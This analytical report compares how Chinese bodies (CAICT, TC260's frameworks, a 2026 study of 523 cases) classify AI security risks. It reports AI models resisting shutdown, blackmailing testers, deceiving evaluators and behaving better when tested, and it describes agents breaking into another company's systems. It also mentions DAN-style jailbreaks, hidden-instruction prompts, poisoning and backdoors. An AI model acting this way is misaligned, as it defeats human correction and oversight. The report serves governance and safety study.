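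CAICT links loss of control to emergence (涌现), the appearance in large models of abilities that smaller ones lack. It argues that developers cannot predict from theory which abilities will emerge or set their limits precisely through training, so a model's behaviour may become uncontrollable (行为不可控). It supports this with experiments on models from 2025.

In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow it. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the testers into stopping its imminent shutdown in 84% of runs. CAICT calls this "strategic deception", although blackmail is closer to coercion. It also cites research in which models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely when tested than in real settings. Researchers set up the conflicts in the shutdown experiments, so the percentages don't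 measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The experiments do show that a model can resist shutdown, which the protections of 2020 had not allowed for.

In its opening chapter, before introducing the two categories, CAICT warns of poor autonomous judgment, failures of value alignment (价值对齐失效) and even technical loss of control (技术失控), which it calls systemic problems that go beyond traditional vulnerabilities. It does not assign them to either category there, but its remedies suggest that they are endogenous. CAICT holds that research and development directly determine a system's endogenous security, and it makes alignment one of developers' tasks at that stage.

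The alignment work has three parts. Developers first train a model on examples that teach it what is dangerous and what is factual. They then show it safe and unsafe answers to compare, a method called direct preference optimisation. Finally, a second model scores groups of answers, and the developers use the scores to adjust the first model further.

CAICT recommends several tests for models that appear to comply but secretly break the rules. Developers can disguise whether the model is in training, under evaluation or in use, so that it cannot behave well only when tested. They can also hide a check for dangerous abilities inside a routine task, and monitor both the model's written reasoning and its final answer.

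A company that builds on someone else's model can do little of this. CAICT points out that such a company does not know the model's data or parameters and can only add safeguards afterwards, such as filters or an outside knowledge base, which do not effectively prevent endogenous risks.

In the 2026 report, derivative security includes the misuse of open models, emotional dependence on chatbots, discrimination and false information. CAICT describes a lawsuit in which an American couple accused OpenAI's chatbot of encouraging their 16-year-old son to kill himself, and another over claims that Workday's recruitment software rejected applicants over 40 within seconds. It classifies both cases as derivative because of who was harmed, although it notes OpenAI's admission that the chatbot's safeguards can fail in long conversations.

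### Problems that changed category

Several familiar problems have moved from one category to another since 2019.

| Problem | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in open-source software | Faced by AI itself | Endogenous | Endogenous | Derivative |
| Bias | Caused by application | Endogenous | Both | Both |
| Deepfakes | Caused by application | Mostly left to law | Derivative | Derivative |
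| Loss of control | No entry | Endogenous, if a flaw causes it | Endogenous | Endogenous |

CAICT's reclassification of software flaws is the hardest to explain. In 2024 it listed flaws in open-source projects as endogenous. In 2026 it no longer did so for a comparable flaw in Ollama, a program companies use to run models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. By default, Ollama left a network port open and did not check who was connecting, so an outsider could steal sensitive material or feed the system false information.

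CAICT gives no reason for this change. It may have classified the flaw by the stage at which it enters, since the 2026 passage is about "external" problems (外部性) that come with new uses of AI, and companies add tools like Ollama when they deploy a model. By that criterion, a vulnerability in TensorFlow, which developers use to build models, would still be endogenous and one in Ollama would be derivative, even if an attacker could do the same damage through either.

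CAICT gives several reasons for treating AI security as a changing subject. People now attack models in ordinary language, so amateurs can do it too, and training on huge amounts of data makes faults hard to find. Hallucination and bias are difficult to measure in a standard way. Most importantly, nobody knows the limits of what the models can do, so companies have to prepare for unknown risks as well as fix known vulnerabilities. CAICT adds that it based its analysis on current technology and known risks, and that it will have to update its understanding as these change.

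Its closing chapter considers future AI that might surpass human intelligence or even become self-aware. CAICT writes that it is highly uncertain whether such a system would act in line with humanity's core interests. It calls the risks fundamental and disruptive but classes them as neither endogenous nor derivative. Yet they involve misaligned goals and loss of control, which CAICT elsewhere expects developers to test for before they release a model.

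## The official frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260 published a white paper on AI security standards (人工智能安全标准化白皮书) in 2019. It grouped the standards China would need by what they apply to, such as data and algorithms, systems, services and finished products. In September 2024 the committee published the broader AI Safety Governance Framework (Framework 1.0), which lists 26 risks and pairs each with countermeasures. Framework 2.0 followed a year later and added a class of derivative risks.

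### Two classes in 2024

The Chinese text of Framework 1.0 divides the risks into 内生安全风险 and 应用安全风险, which the official English version translates as "inherent safety risks" and "safety risks in AI applications". Because the English version does not contain the word "endogenous", someone who reads only that version could easily miss that the first class has the same name as Fang's and CAICT's endogenous security.

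TC260 traces 13 risks to technical flaws and another 13 to the misuse, abuse or malicious use of AI.

| Class | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生安全风险) | Models and algorithms | Opacity, bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, adversarial attack |
| Inherent | Data | Unlawful collection, improper or poisoned content, poor labelling, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Defects and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, supply-chain disruption |
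| Application (应用安全风险) | Cyberspace (网络域) | Harmful content, deception and false identities, secrets that staff type into AI services, cyberattacks, flaws that spread when developers reuse a model |
| Application | Real world (现实域) | Accidents and failures in sectors such as transport and medicine, crime, weapons |
| Application | Cognition (认知域) | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
| Application | Ethics (伦理域) | Discrimination and unequal access to AI, upheaval in the social order, AI that becomes uncontrollable |

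The Chinese names of the four application groups all contain 域 ("domain"), because TC260 sorts these risks by where their effects appear. Framework 1.0 therefore uses one rule to choose a risk's class and another to choose its group within the application class. It already listed many of the harms that CAICT would call derivative three months later, but classed them as application risks.

Bias is listed as both an inherent risk and an application risk. As an inherent risk, it comes from designers' choices or poor training data. As an application risk, it comes from people who use AI to profile others by status, income or personality and then treat them unequally. Deliberately scoring loan applicants by ethnicity is therefore an application risk, even if the model is accurate.

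TC260 classes supply-chain disruption as an inherent risk, along with backdoors and software defects. Disruption fits this class less well because the danger TC260 describes comes from another country's trade policy: foreign governments using export restrictions and technology barriers to cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 may reason that chips and tools are parts of an AI system, so losing access to them is a weakness of the system.

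### Where Framework 1.0 puts loss of control

TC260 lists "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" as the last of three ethical risks in the application class. The entry describes an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans. TC260 traces its risks to two sources, technical flaws and people who misuse the system, but this entry mentions neither.

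The phrase "loss of control" also appears among the real-world risks, in an entry about AI in finance, energy, traffic and medicine. The entry lists it with degraded performance and interruptions of service, and gives the cause as improper use or an outside attack. A self-driving car that swerves after someone tampers with its software would belong here. Its passengers lose control only as a driver does on ice, because the car has no aim of its own.

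The framework has no entry for misalignment, but TC260 does ask developers in its guidelines to produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that risks to values and ethics stay controllable. TC260 thus makes alignment the developers' task, although it lists uncontrollable AI, which alignment might help prevent, as an application risk.

### Pairing risks with measures

A table at the end of Framework 1.0 matches each risk to numbered technical measures and broader governance measures. The following rows show five risks that writers on AI security often dispute.

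| Problem | Position in Framework 1.0 | Technical measures that TC260 assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Inherent: models and algorithms | Clearer explanations of a system's structure, reasoning and outputs |
| Unreliable output | Inherent: models and algorithms | The same, plus secure development standards |
| Weapons knowledge | Application: real world | Limits on what a service will do; tracing of its end use |
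| Changes in employment | Application: ethics | Checks against discrimination; emergency controls in key sectors |
| Loss of control | Application: ethics | Emergency controls in key sectors |

The single-sentence measure for loss of control is that AI systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. This rule governs deployment, so it would help a hospital stop its ordering agent but would not cover an AI that copied itself to a rented server outside these areas.

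The measures for employment fit the problem even less well. TC260 assigns them to a general entry on upheaval in the social order, which covers changing views of employment, childbearing and education. Filtering training data for discrimination and preparing for emergencies would do little for people whose jobs have disappeared.

A measure can fall on the other side of the division from the risk it addresses, as happens with weapons knowledge. TC260 treats the danger as misuse, and its table prescribes restrictions on service. But among the measures for inherent data risks, it also tells developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training data. The table links that instruction to improper content in the data, not to weapons, so a developer who read only the weapons row would miss the measure that acts earliest.

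At least one pairing looks like a mistake. For accidents and failures in sectors such as transport and medicine, the table lists only end-use tracing, which is meant to keep AI from being used to make weapons. The neighbouring measure, which would stop a system from providing services beyond its preset scope, seems a much better match for a car or a diagnostic program.

The governance measures are broader still. All 13 application risks share one set, including tiered management, traceability, public education and international cooperation, so the same measures apply to loss of control and to fake news. One measure could still matter for advanced systems. TC260 wants AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold to be registered, and to be protected at every stage from design to maintenance.

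The guidelines for users in key sectors also say they should keep AI under human authorisation, avoid relying on it completely for decisions, and be able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. Users should record each time a person rejects an AI decision and study the disagreement. In the hospital, staff might learn from a log of refused orders that the agent keeps trying to fill the shelves.

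### A third class in 2025

TC260 and China's national cybersecurity emergency team released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Its drafters wrote in the preface that progress had gone "beyond expectation", according to the China Daily report *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). They pointed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and to small open models that make AI cheap to deploy.

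Version 2.0 of the framework keeps the inherent and application classes and adds a third, 应用衍生安全风险. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, translates this heading as "Derivative risks from AI applications" in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The class covers the effects of large-scale adoption on society and the environment, including lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education.

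This class covers harms that can occur without a technical flaw or misuse. If every hospital in a province replaced its pharmacists with accurate chatbots, the pharmacists would lose their jobs even though the software worked and nobody misused it. Framework 1.0 lacked this class, so such effects fell under application risks, alongside phishing and fraud.

TC260's derivative class is narrower than CAICT's, which includes misuse. TC260 has three classes, so it can put misuse under application risks and reserve 衍生 (derivative) for wider consequences. TC260's Chinese phrase, 应用衍生, also means that the risks derive from the application of AI, whereas CAICT describes derivative problems as endogenous risks that extend outwards.

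Jiang reports that the new class, derivative risks, includes loss of control, listed after jobs and the strain that data centres put on electricity, land and water. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also gives self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme example of a derivative risk, although it wrongly credits Framework 1.0 with all three classes. TC260 moved loss of control from application risks to derivative risks, while CAICT's reports of 2024 and 2026 put it under endogenous security, so two official or semi-official bodies disagree about whether it is endogenous or derivative.

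The description of the risk is close to the one from 2024. The main addition, in Jiang's translation, is the possibility of sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what people expect. An organisation that adds safeguards in step with a system's abilities could fall behind after such a leap.

Job losses moved to the derivative class, with a much fuller explanation. The drafters argue that as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy, labour loses value and demand for traditional work falls sharply. Sheehan and Singer call this a marked upgrade from the "brief and ambiguous" reference of 2024. The older warning about changing views of employment and childbearing remains.

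Jiang, by contrast, keeps weapons knowledge under misuse and real-world threats. The drafters call the danger a loss of control over knowledge and capabilities, the sense that Li Qiang's glossary also records for 失控. They worry that training data may include the foundations of weapons science, and that an extremist could combine these with retrieval-augmented generation, which some systems add so that the model looks up documents before it answers.

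The new class was not needed for opacity and hallucination, which are faults of the technology even before it is widely adopted. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to classify because their risks come from both flaws and misuse. A defect in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 is the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks. They find its technical response unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

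### Final decisions and circuit breakers

Framework 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and human control comes first. People should have a system of control at critical stages and keep the final decision. For extreme situations, Framework 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Jiang adds that the principles require value alignment.

These measures act at different points. Value alignment acts on the model, mainly through training. The rule that people make the final decision applies at deployment and governs how an organisation uses the model's output. A circuit breaker, like Fang's hoop, restrains the system from outside. None of these measures acts on society as a whole, although the risk they address now belongs to a class defined by effects on society and the environment.

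In the hospital, the first measure would mean retraining the ordering agent so that it did not treat full shelves as the overriding goal. The second would require a pharmacist to approve its orders. The third might halt all purchasing when spending rose too fast. A pharmacist who had to approve hundreds of orders a day might soon stop reading them, so keeping the final decision with a human depends on staffing as well as software.

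Framework 2.0 also arranges its guidelines by stage of a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to use. The 2024 version addressed developers, service providers and two groups of users in turn. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in the new guidelines. They call for developers to be able to return to an earlier version during research, for external tools to be checked for vulnerabilities before deployment, and for operators to keep logs after that.

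Guidelines for each stage help with loss of control because they provide several chances to catch an agent's unwanted goal, whichever of the three classes the problem falls in. Such a goal may not show up in tests and may cause damage only after the agent gains access to money or equipment. The guidelines are less explicit about who must act, particularly when one company trains the model, another adds tools and a hospital runs the resulting system.

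### Three factors and five levels

Framework 1.0 proposed classifying and grading AI systems. In Framework 2.0, TC260 also proposes grading the risks by the system's level of intelligence (what it can do), the nature of the application (what people use it for) and the scale (how widely they use it). SESEC lists five resulting levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

A chatbot that suggests recipes to 100 million people operates at a large scale, but its application is fairly harmless. The hospital's medicine chatbot has far fewer users, but a mistake can injure a patient. An agent that orders drugs for every hospital in a province would probably rank higher than either, because it combines greater autonomy with a sensitive application and a large scale.

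The grade is separate from the class. Hallucination is an inherent risk in both the recipe chatbot and the medicine chatbot, but it deserves more attention in the second. A regulator can therefore set priorities without first deciding whether an injury is inherent, applied or derivative. But the method depends on someone's judgement of how intelligent a system is. If abilities can increase sharply and unexpectedly, as the drafters fear, a grade given at launch could soon be too low.

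Sheehan and Singer consider the grading system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters let regulators in each sector adapt the system, so health and transport regulators could weight the same factor differently. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classification and grading. SESEC gives its title as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*.

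### How much the framework reveals about policy

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0. In the commentary that Sheehan and Singer quote, he writes that it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", and gives weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples.

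TC260 had already included both risks in Framework 1.0 in 2024, warning that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that AI might try to seize control. Hong's reading is more persuasive as a judgement about emphasis. Loss of control now has a governing principle and its own measures, and it comes first in an appendix. Previously, it shared one sentence about emergency controls with upheaval in the social order.

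Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, goes further and calls the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He argues that its core aim has changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. His commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which guided the drafting, so it is better evidence of how the regulator wants people to read the framework than of how much practice will change.

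Lin (2025) writes in the Science and Technology Daily article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the Chinese government drafted the framework with research bodies and companies. Sheehan and Singer note that the framework's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. The text therefore records what a broad group of experts could agree on under the regulator's guidance.

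Sheehan and Singer treat it as useful evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks, but not of how the Party ranks the nearly 30 risks. Control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they expect that to continue. They also think Beijing still gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic, although TC260's official English text could suggest that the passages on catastrophe are there mainly for foreign readers. The release took place at China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. The first framework had also led quickly to domestic work. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 issued a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling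 AI-generated content have since taken effect.

The labelling standards are also a reason to be cautious about expecting similar standards for loss of control. Labels serve the long-standing concern with content, and a regulator can easily check whether a video carries one. A standard for testing whether an agent would resist shutdown is much harder to write. Sheehan and Singer say China's system for evaluating the risks of frontier models is behind that of the United States.

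### New documents in 2026

TC260 released its *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the guidelines cover the development, provision and use of AI applications and emphasise human leadership over AI systems. The guidelines are a reference document, like the frameworks.

Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to the official notice, published as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters updated the classification of risks but kept the underlying sequence of classifying risks, responding with technology and governing comprehensively (风险分类、技术应对、综合治理). The three classes remain, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) translates them as endogenous, application and derivative risks. It also notes a dedicated framework for managing the risks of agents.

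The Foreign Ministry used similar vocabulary the next day. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Beijing takes seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, in the wording of ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). "Secondary" probably translates 衍生. Guo also called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

The largest structural change in Framework 3.0 concerns agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines). The framework makes them separate entries among the application risks, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explains that what an agent computes in cyberspace can now carry over into the physical world. The drafters also discuss models that deceived their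 evaluators and refused commands to shut down, so their examples of lost control are no longer only predictions.

The new version still lists disrupted supply chains as an inherent risk. OhmyNews sees a political difference between American debate, which concentrates on the power of frontier models, and TC260's list, which also covers threats to ideology and social order and includes other countries' export controls as a danger to AI safety.

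Under an appendix on managing agents, each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and remove any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to the way a company hires, authorises and dismisses staff. The appendix builds on GB/Z 185-2026, an earlier Chinese guidance document on agent identity.

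Under these rules, the hospital's ordering agent could pay only certain suppliers, and large orders would require a signature. If the hospital replaced the agent, staff would also have to make sure the old one could no longer buy anything.

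## A study that sorted 523 cases

*Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 523 cases into two categories, whereas TC260's frameworks list risks without counting how often each has occurred. Fang is the last of the five authors. The paper appeared in 中国工程科学, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and the academy supported it through a project on supervising large models with a 保险箍, the "hoop" from Fang's book.

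The two categories are endogenous security (内生安全) and application security (应用安全). The English abstract translates the first as "internal safety", so a search there for "endogenous" will not find it. Derivative security (衍生安全), the other half of Fang's 2020 scheme, is not one of the two categories.

### Sorting by what sets the risk off

Jia and colleagues sort risks by what triggers them. A risk is endogenous if it comes from a model's technical characteristics, inherent defects or unintended spontaneous behaviour, generally with no malicious outsider involved. It is an application risk if an outsider deliberately attacks or exploits the model. The hospital chatbot's hallucinated dose is therefore endogenous, even though the injured patient is outside the system.

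This rule reclassifies several familiar problems. Data poisoning is endogenous under Gu and colleagues' definition and an inherent risk for TC260, but here it is an application risk because it requires an attacker. Adversarial examples are reclassified in the same way.

The study has no category for harms that involve neither a faulty model nor an attacker, such as pharmacists losing their jobs to an accurate chatbot. *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by Li, Qi and Fang, two of whom also worked on the study, comes closer to covering such effects. It proposes three quite different dimensions. One of them, 技术统治度 ("technical dominance"), covers how far AI has penetrated infrastructure and how readily users accept its output.

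Jia and colleagues also define application security in two ways. In their theoretical discussion, it includes mistaken use and changes in a model's surroundings, and the outsider may be a well-meaning user. When they classify cases, they require clear intent to attack (明确的攻击意图). Suppose a nurse enters a child's weight as 80 kilograms instead of 8, and the chatbot correctly calculates a dose for 80. This is an application risk under the broader definition, but it fits no category under the narrower one, because nobody attacked the chatbot and it made no error.

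Sorting cases by trigger is meant to help with remedies. Jia and colleagues borrow two approaches from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Safety-I aims to prevent known failures from recurring, which suits attacks that a defender can identify and block. Safety-II aims to keep a system working under varied conditions. Jia and colleagues apply it to endogenous risks because they regard hallucination and bias as unavoidable by-products of how models learn. Wu makes a similar claim about flaws that accompany a function, but Jia and colleagues do not propose his voting structure.

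### From publications to labelled cards

Jia and colleagues began by searching the literature, mainly for highly cited conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They selected 219 core publications: 121 conference papers, 48 journal articles, 32 preprints and 18 technical reports. From these they drew ten dimensions for describing a case, five technical (such as training and safety mechanisms) and five social (such as user interaction and regulation).

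They then gathered cases from the literature, the AI Incident Database and other public reports, and recorded each on a "risk label card" (风险标签卡片). The cases they kept run from January 2021 to December 2024. The United States accounts for 210, China for 143, the European Union for 93 and other places for 77. About 41% come from internet technology companies.

The paper's example card concerns "DAN", short for "do anything now", a role that users told ChatGPT to play so that it would ignore its restrictions. The card has room for only one label, which is application security because a user sets out to get around the rules. But another entry on the card mentions a possible conflict between two aims of the model's training, to be safe and to follow instructions. Elsewhere, the paper describes conflicts between a model's objectives as a source of endogenous risk.

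Six language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, did the first round of labelling. Each read a case and described the risk, its cause, its effects and possible countermeasures. A program then converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and measured how similar they were. If they were similar enough, the most representative description was kept. If not, the case went to three specialists with more than two years' experience in AI security or algorithm ethics, and two more specialists settled the few remaining disputes.

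To check the procedure, Jia and colleagues compared it with purely human labelling on 100 cases, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Human labelling scored 0.74 and the combined procedure 0.89. If there were only two labels and each applied to half the cases, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. A kappa of 0.74 would then mean agreement on 87 cases in 100, and 0.89 on 94 or 95.

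The labels became more consistent, but they can still be wrong. The specialists saw only the cards on which the models disagreed, so if all six models misread a case in the same way, its card passed without human review. Shared errors also limit Wu's voting design. Jia and colleagues do not report how many cards reached a specialist. They also do not say which of a card's fields the kappa figures cover, so the figures may not describe the choice between endogenous and application security.

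### 255 and 268

Jia and colleagues clustered the 523 cards by similarity into 28 types of risk. They assigned types covering a total of 255 cases to endogenous security and types covering the other 268 to application security, then combined the types into nine classes.

| Category | Class | Examples of types |
|---|---|---|
| Endogenous | Hallucination | False facts; reasoning that contradicts itself |
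| Endogenous | Bias and discrimination | Unfair decisions about a group; stereotypes |
| Endogenous | Limits of ability and transparency | Misleading answers to tasks the model cannot do; claims with no traceable source |
| Endogenous | Privacy and sensitive information | Unintended leaks of personal or commercial data |
| Application | Training contamination | Data poisoning; backdoors |
| Application | Adversarial examples | Inputs built with or without knowledge of the model's interior |
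| Application | Prompt manipulation | Role-play such as DAN; instructions hidden in a document |
| Application | Service abuse | Floods of requests; unauthorised deployment |
| Application | Information theft | Copying a model; reconstructing its training data |

Jia and colleagues chose the two categories before they clustered the cases, and every card had a field for one or the other, so a third category was unlikely to emerge. They still present the two-sided pattern as a finding from the clusters.

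The near-even split, 49% to 51%, does not measure how common each kind of risk is, because the cases came from research papers and incident records, which favour new attacks and failures that somebody noticed. Each case also gets one card, however often the problem occurs, so a hallucination that millions of users meet could count the same as a backdoor that a laboratory demonstrates once.

In the last selection step, Jia and colleagues kept only high-confidence cards, and they do not say how many they dropped. This step may matter more for the boundary between the categories, because cases with both an internal flaw and an outside attacker are among the hardest to label. The filter could have removed many of them and made the two categories look more distinct than they are.

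The total for each side also depends on the sorting rule. Training contamination, adversarial examples, prompt manipulation and information theft all exploit weaknesses in a model. Sorting the cases by where the weakness lies, as in Fang's earlier scheme, could make a large part of the 268 endogenous. Jia and colleagues do not give the number of cases in each class, so readers cannot redo the count.

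They tested the finished classification by asking three other experts to apply it to seven AI applications. They report that it covered more than 85% of risks and classified more than 87% correctly. However, their results table lists ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for coverage and 4.3 for accuracy, with 0.85 and 0.87 beside them as measures of agreement among the experts. The two percentages may therefore reflect how much the experts agreed, and be weak evidence of how well the classification performed.

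### The severity score

Each risk also receives a severity rating. Jia and colleagues adapt DREAD, an existing method that scores a risk on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Each score runs from 1 to 9. They combine the five into two numbers:

Impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users

Likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × exploitability + 0.2 × discoverability

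The weights come from experts who compared the factors in pairs. For example, they judged damage to be one and a half times as important as the number of people affected, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A grid then turns the two numbers into a level of risk.

| | Likelihood above 7 | Likelihood above 3, up to 7 | Likelihood of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact above 7 | High | High | Medium |
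| Impact above 3, up to 7 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Impact of 3 or less | Low | Low | Low |

The first two columns are identical. Once likelihood passes 3, any further increase makes no difference to the level, and impact alone decides it.

Discoverability is the least intuitive factor. A flaw scores high if it shows up in ordinary use and low if it is well hidden, which can lower its likelihood score by up to 1.6 points. This makes sense for estimating how soon an attacker will find a flaw, but less sense for a backdoor that an attacker has already planted or a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it, because concealment is part of the danger in those cases. Jia and colleagues seem to agree, since they write that low discoverability helps push up the impact rating of hallucinations and poisoned training, although their formula for impact does not include discoverability.

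The study also describes endogenous risks as typically frequent and of low to medium harm, and application risks as rare but very harmful. But it rates private data leaks, an endogenous risk, as unlikely but damaging, and prompt manipulation, an application risk, as extremely easy to carry out and repeat. Its worked example is another exception, since it is an endogenous risk with the highest possible impact.

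### Checking the drug example

The example concerns a chatbot in a search engine that answered patients' questions about medicines. Jia and colleagues give damage 9, because wrong answers could kill, and affected users 9, because people all over the world use search engines. Reproducibility is 7, exploitability 8 (anyone can ask a question) and discoverability 6 (a patient would struggle to spot the error). The calculation is then:

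Impact = 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 = 9

Likelihood = 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.2

Both numbers are above 7, so the risk is high. Jia and colleagues call it an urgent, large-scale public safety problem. As evidence, they write that only 54% of the chatbot's 500 answers agreed with scientific consensus, that 42% could cause mild or moderate harm, and that 22% could cause severe harm or death.

The 54%, 42% and 22% are shares of the ratings for 20 selected answers, not all 500. They come from Andrikyan, Sametinger and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2025), which reports on tests of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in April 2023. The researchers asked ten questions about each of 50 commonly prescribed drugs. Three of them then picked out 20 answers that were inaccurate, incomplete or possibly dangerous, and seven experts in medication safety rated only those. BMJ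 Group, the journal's publisher, also said in its press release that the experts had assessed a subset.

The full set looks considerably better. Andrikyan and colleagues could check 484 answers against a reference site, and the average accuracy score was 88.7%. They found at least one inconsistency in 126 answers (26%), and 16 answers were wholly inconsistent with the reference. Experts rated the danger of only 20 answers, so the share of all 500 that could cause severe harm is unknown. It would be under 1% if those 20 included every dangerous answer, but there is no way to be sure they did.

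Even for the 20 answers, the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for severe harm or death of 10% to 40%. The experts rated the likelihood of harm separately and judged it highly likely in only 3% of cases. Andrikyan and colleagues say they wanted to examine the quality of risky answers closely, not to measure how common such answers are.

The mistake does not change the result of the calculation, because none of the five factors is the share of answers that are wrong. Reproducibility is the closest, but Andrikyan and colleagues collected one answer to each question about each drug, so they did not test whether the same error would recur. Even if reproducibility fell from 7 to 1, likelihood would be 4.8 and the risk would still be high.

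The damage score matters more. Lowering it from 9 to 6 would bring impact to 7.2 and leave the risk high, but lowering it to 5 would bring impact to 6.6 and the risk down to medium. A single answer that could kill a patient may justify a 9, whether such answers make up 22% of the total or 1%. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would want to know that percentage, but could not learn it from the severity score.

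### No type for misalignment or loss of control

None of the four endogenous classes, or the ten types within them, covers a model that pursues the wrong goal or resists correction. The definition of endogenous security seems broad enough to include such misalignment, because it covers a model's unintended spontaneous behaviour (非预期自发行为), which describes the hospital's ordering agent.

Jia and colleagues use the term 能力越界 for one type of case, in which a model attempts a task beyond its competence without disclosing its limits. The name is misleading because it literally means that an ability "crosses a boundary", which could suggest a system that exceeds its authority. The type includes a chatbot that makes up answers about a rare disease, but not an agent that competently evades a spending limit.

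Jia and colleagues want developers to improve value alignment (价值对齐) as part of endogenous security, and they recommend training on human feedback to reduce bias in general chatbots. But they do not list alignment failure as a risk. The 2018 CAICT white paper also omitted it, when there was far less evidence of such failures.

The choice of sources may explain part of this. The search terms Jia and colleagues name include "risk", "attack" and "vulnerability", but not "alignment" or "control". Their cases end in December 2024, before the 2025 shutdown and blackmail experiments that CAICT cites. Most of the types concern what a model writes or what an attacker does to it, and relatively few systems in those years could act for long on their own.

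One of their defences would still help restrain the ordering agent, even though no attacker is involved. They recommend strict limits on permissions for models that can call other software and carry out operations, but they put this under application security, as protection against adversarial inputs and manipulated prompts. A company that followed the paper category by category could overlook this other use, because the advice on endogenous risks deals with checking facts, reducing bias and protecting private data.

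The ratings do not cover large-scale loss of control. An early diagram in the paper has a fourth level of impact, "catastrophic", which the final grid omits. Jia and colleagues explain that catastrophic risks have very low probability, very high impact and complicated causes, so specialists should assess them separately, beyond ordinary regulation. They consider three levels enough for now because language models still run in controlled environments and behave within predictable limits.

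This premise was reasonable for most chatbots in the sample, but it became harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into another company's systems. The method also depends heavily on it. A damage score can stop at 9 without losing much if a model's behaviour is predictable, but otherwise the score treats a fatal drug error and a disaster affecting millions as equally damaging.

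Jia and colleagues expect their classification to change, and they let specialists add new features when a case does not fit. They suggest using the same process to assess catastrophic risks in the future, but they do not say who would begin such an assessment or what evidence would show that a model was no longer under control.

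## National security and governance scholars

Scholars of law, politics and international relations usually begin with the state or society that AI might harm. Almost every serious harm they consider occurs outside the AI system, so sorting risks by where the harm occurs would make nearly all of them derivative (衍生). Many of these scholars sort risks by other criteria, such as who suffers or how early people can foresee a danger. Their definitions rarely use 内生安全 ("endogenous security") or 衍生安全 ("derivative security"), although several make a similar distinction in other words.

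Most of their articles are conceptual. An author defines a kind of risk, illustrates it with a few cases and argues for a remedy. These articles are good evidence of how Chinese scholars reason about AI, but they do not show how often a risk occurs or what the government has decided.

### Threats to political security

Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan (2022), of China University of Mining and Technology, write about political security (政治安全), which covers a country's sovereignty, territory, government, political system and ideology, in *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理* ("How AI Affects Political Security and How to Govern the Risks"). They see a state's sovereignty over its networks, its official ideology and its political institutions as the three main things AI could harm. For example, a foreign power could use AI to work out a population's political leanings and then send people material that turns them against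 their government.

CAICT's 2024 and 2026 reports would class such harm as derivative. Zhang and Xu write that AI "induces" (诱发) it, which expresses a similar idea without using the term.

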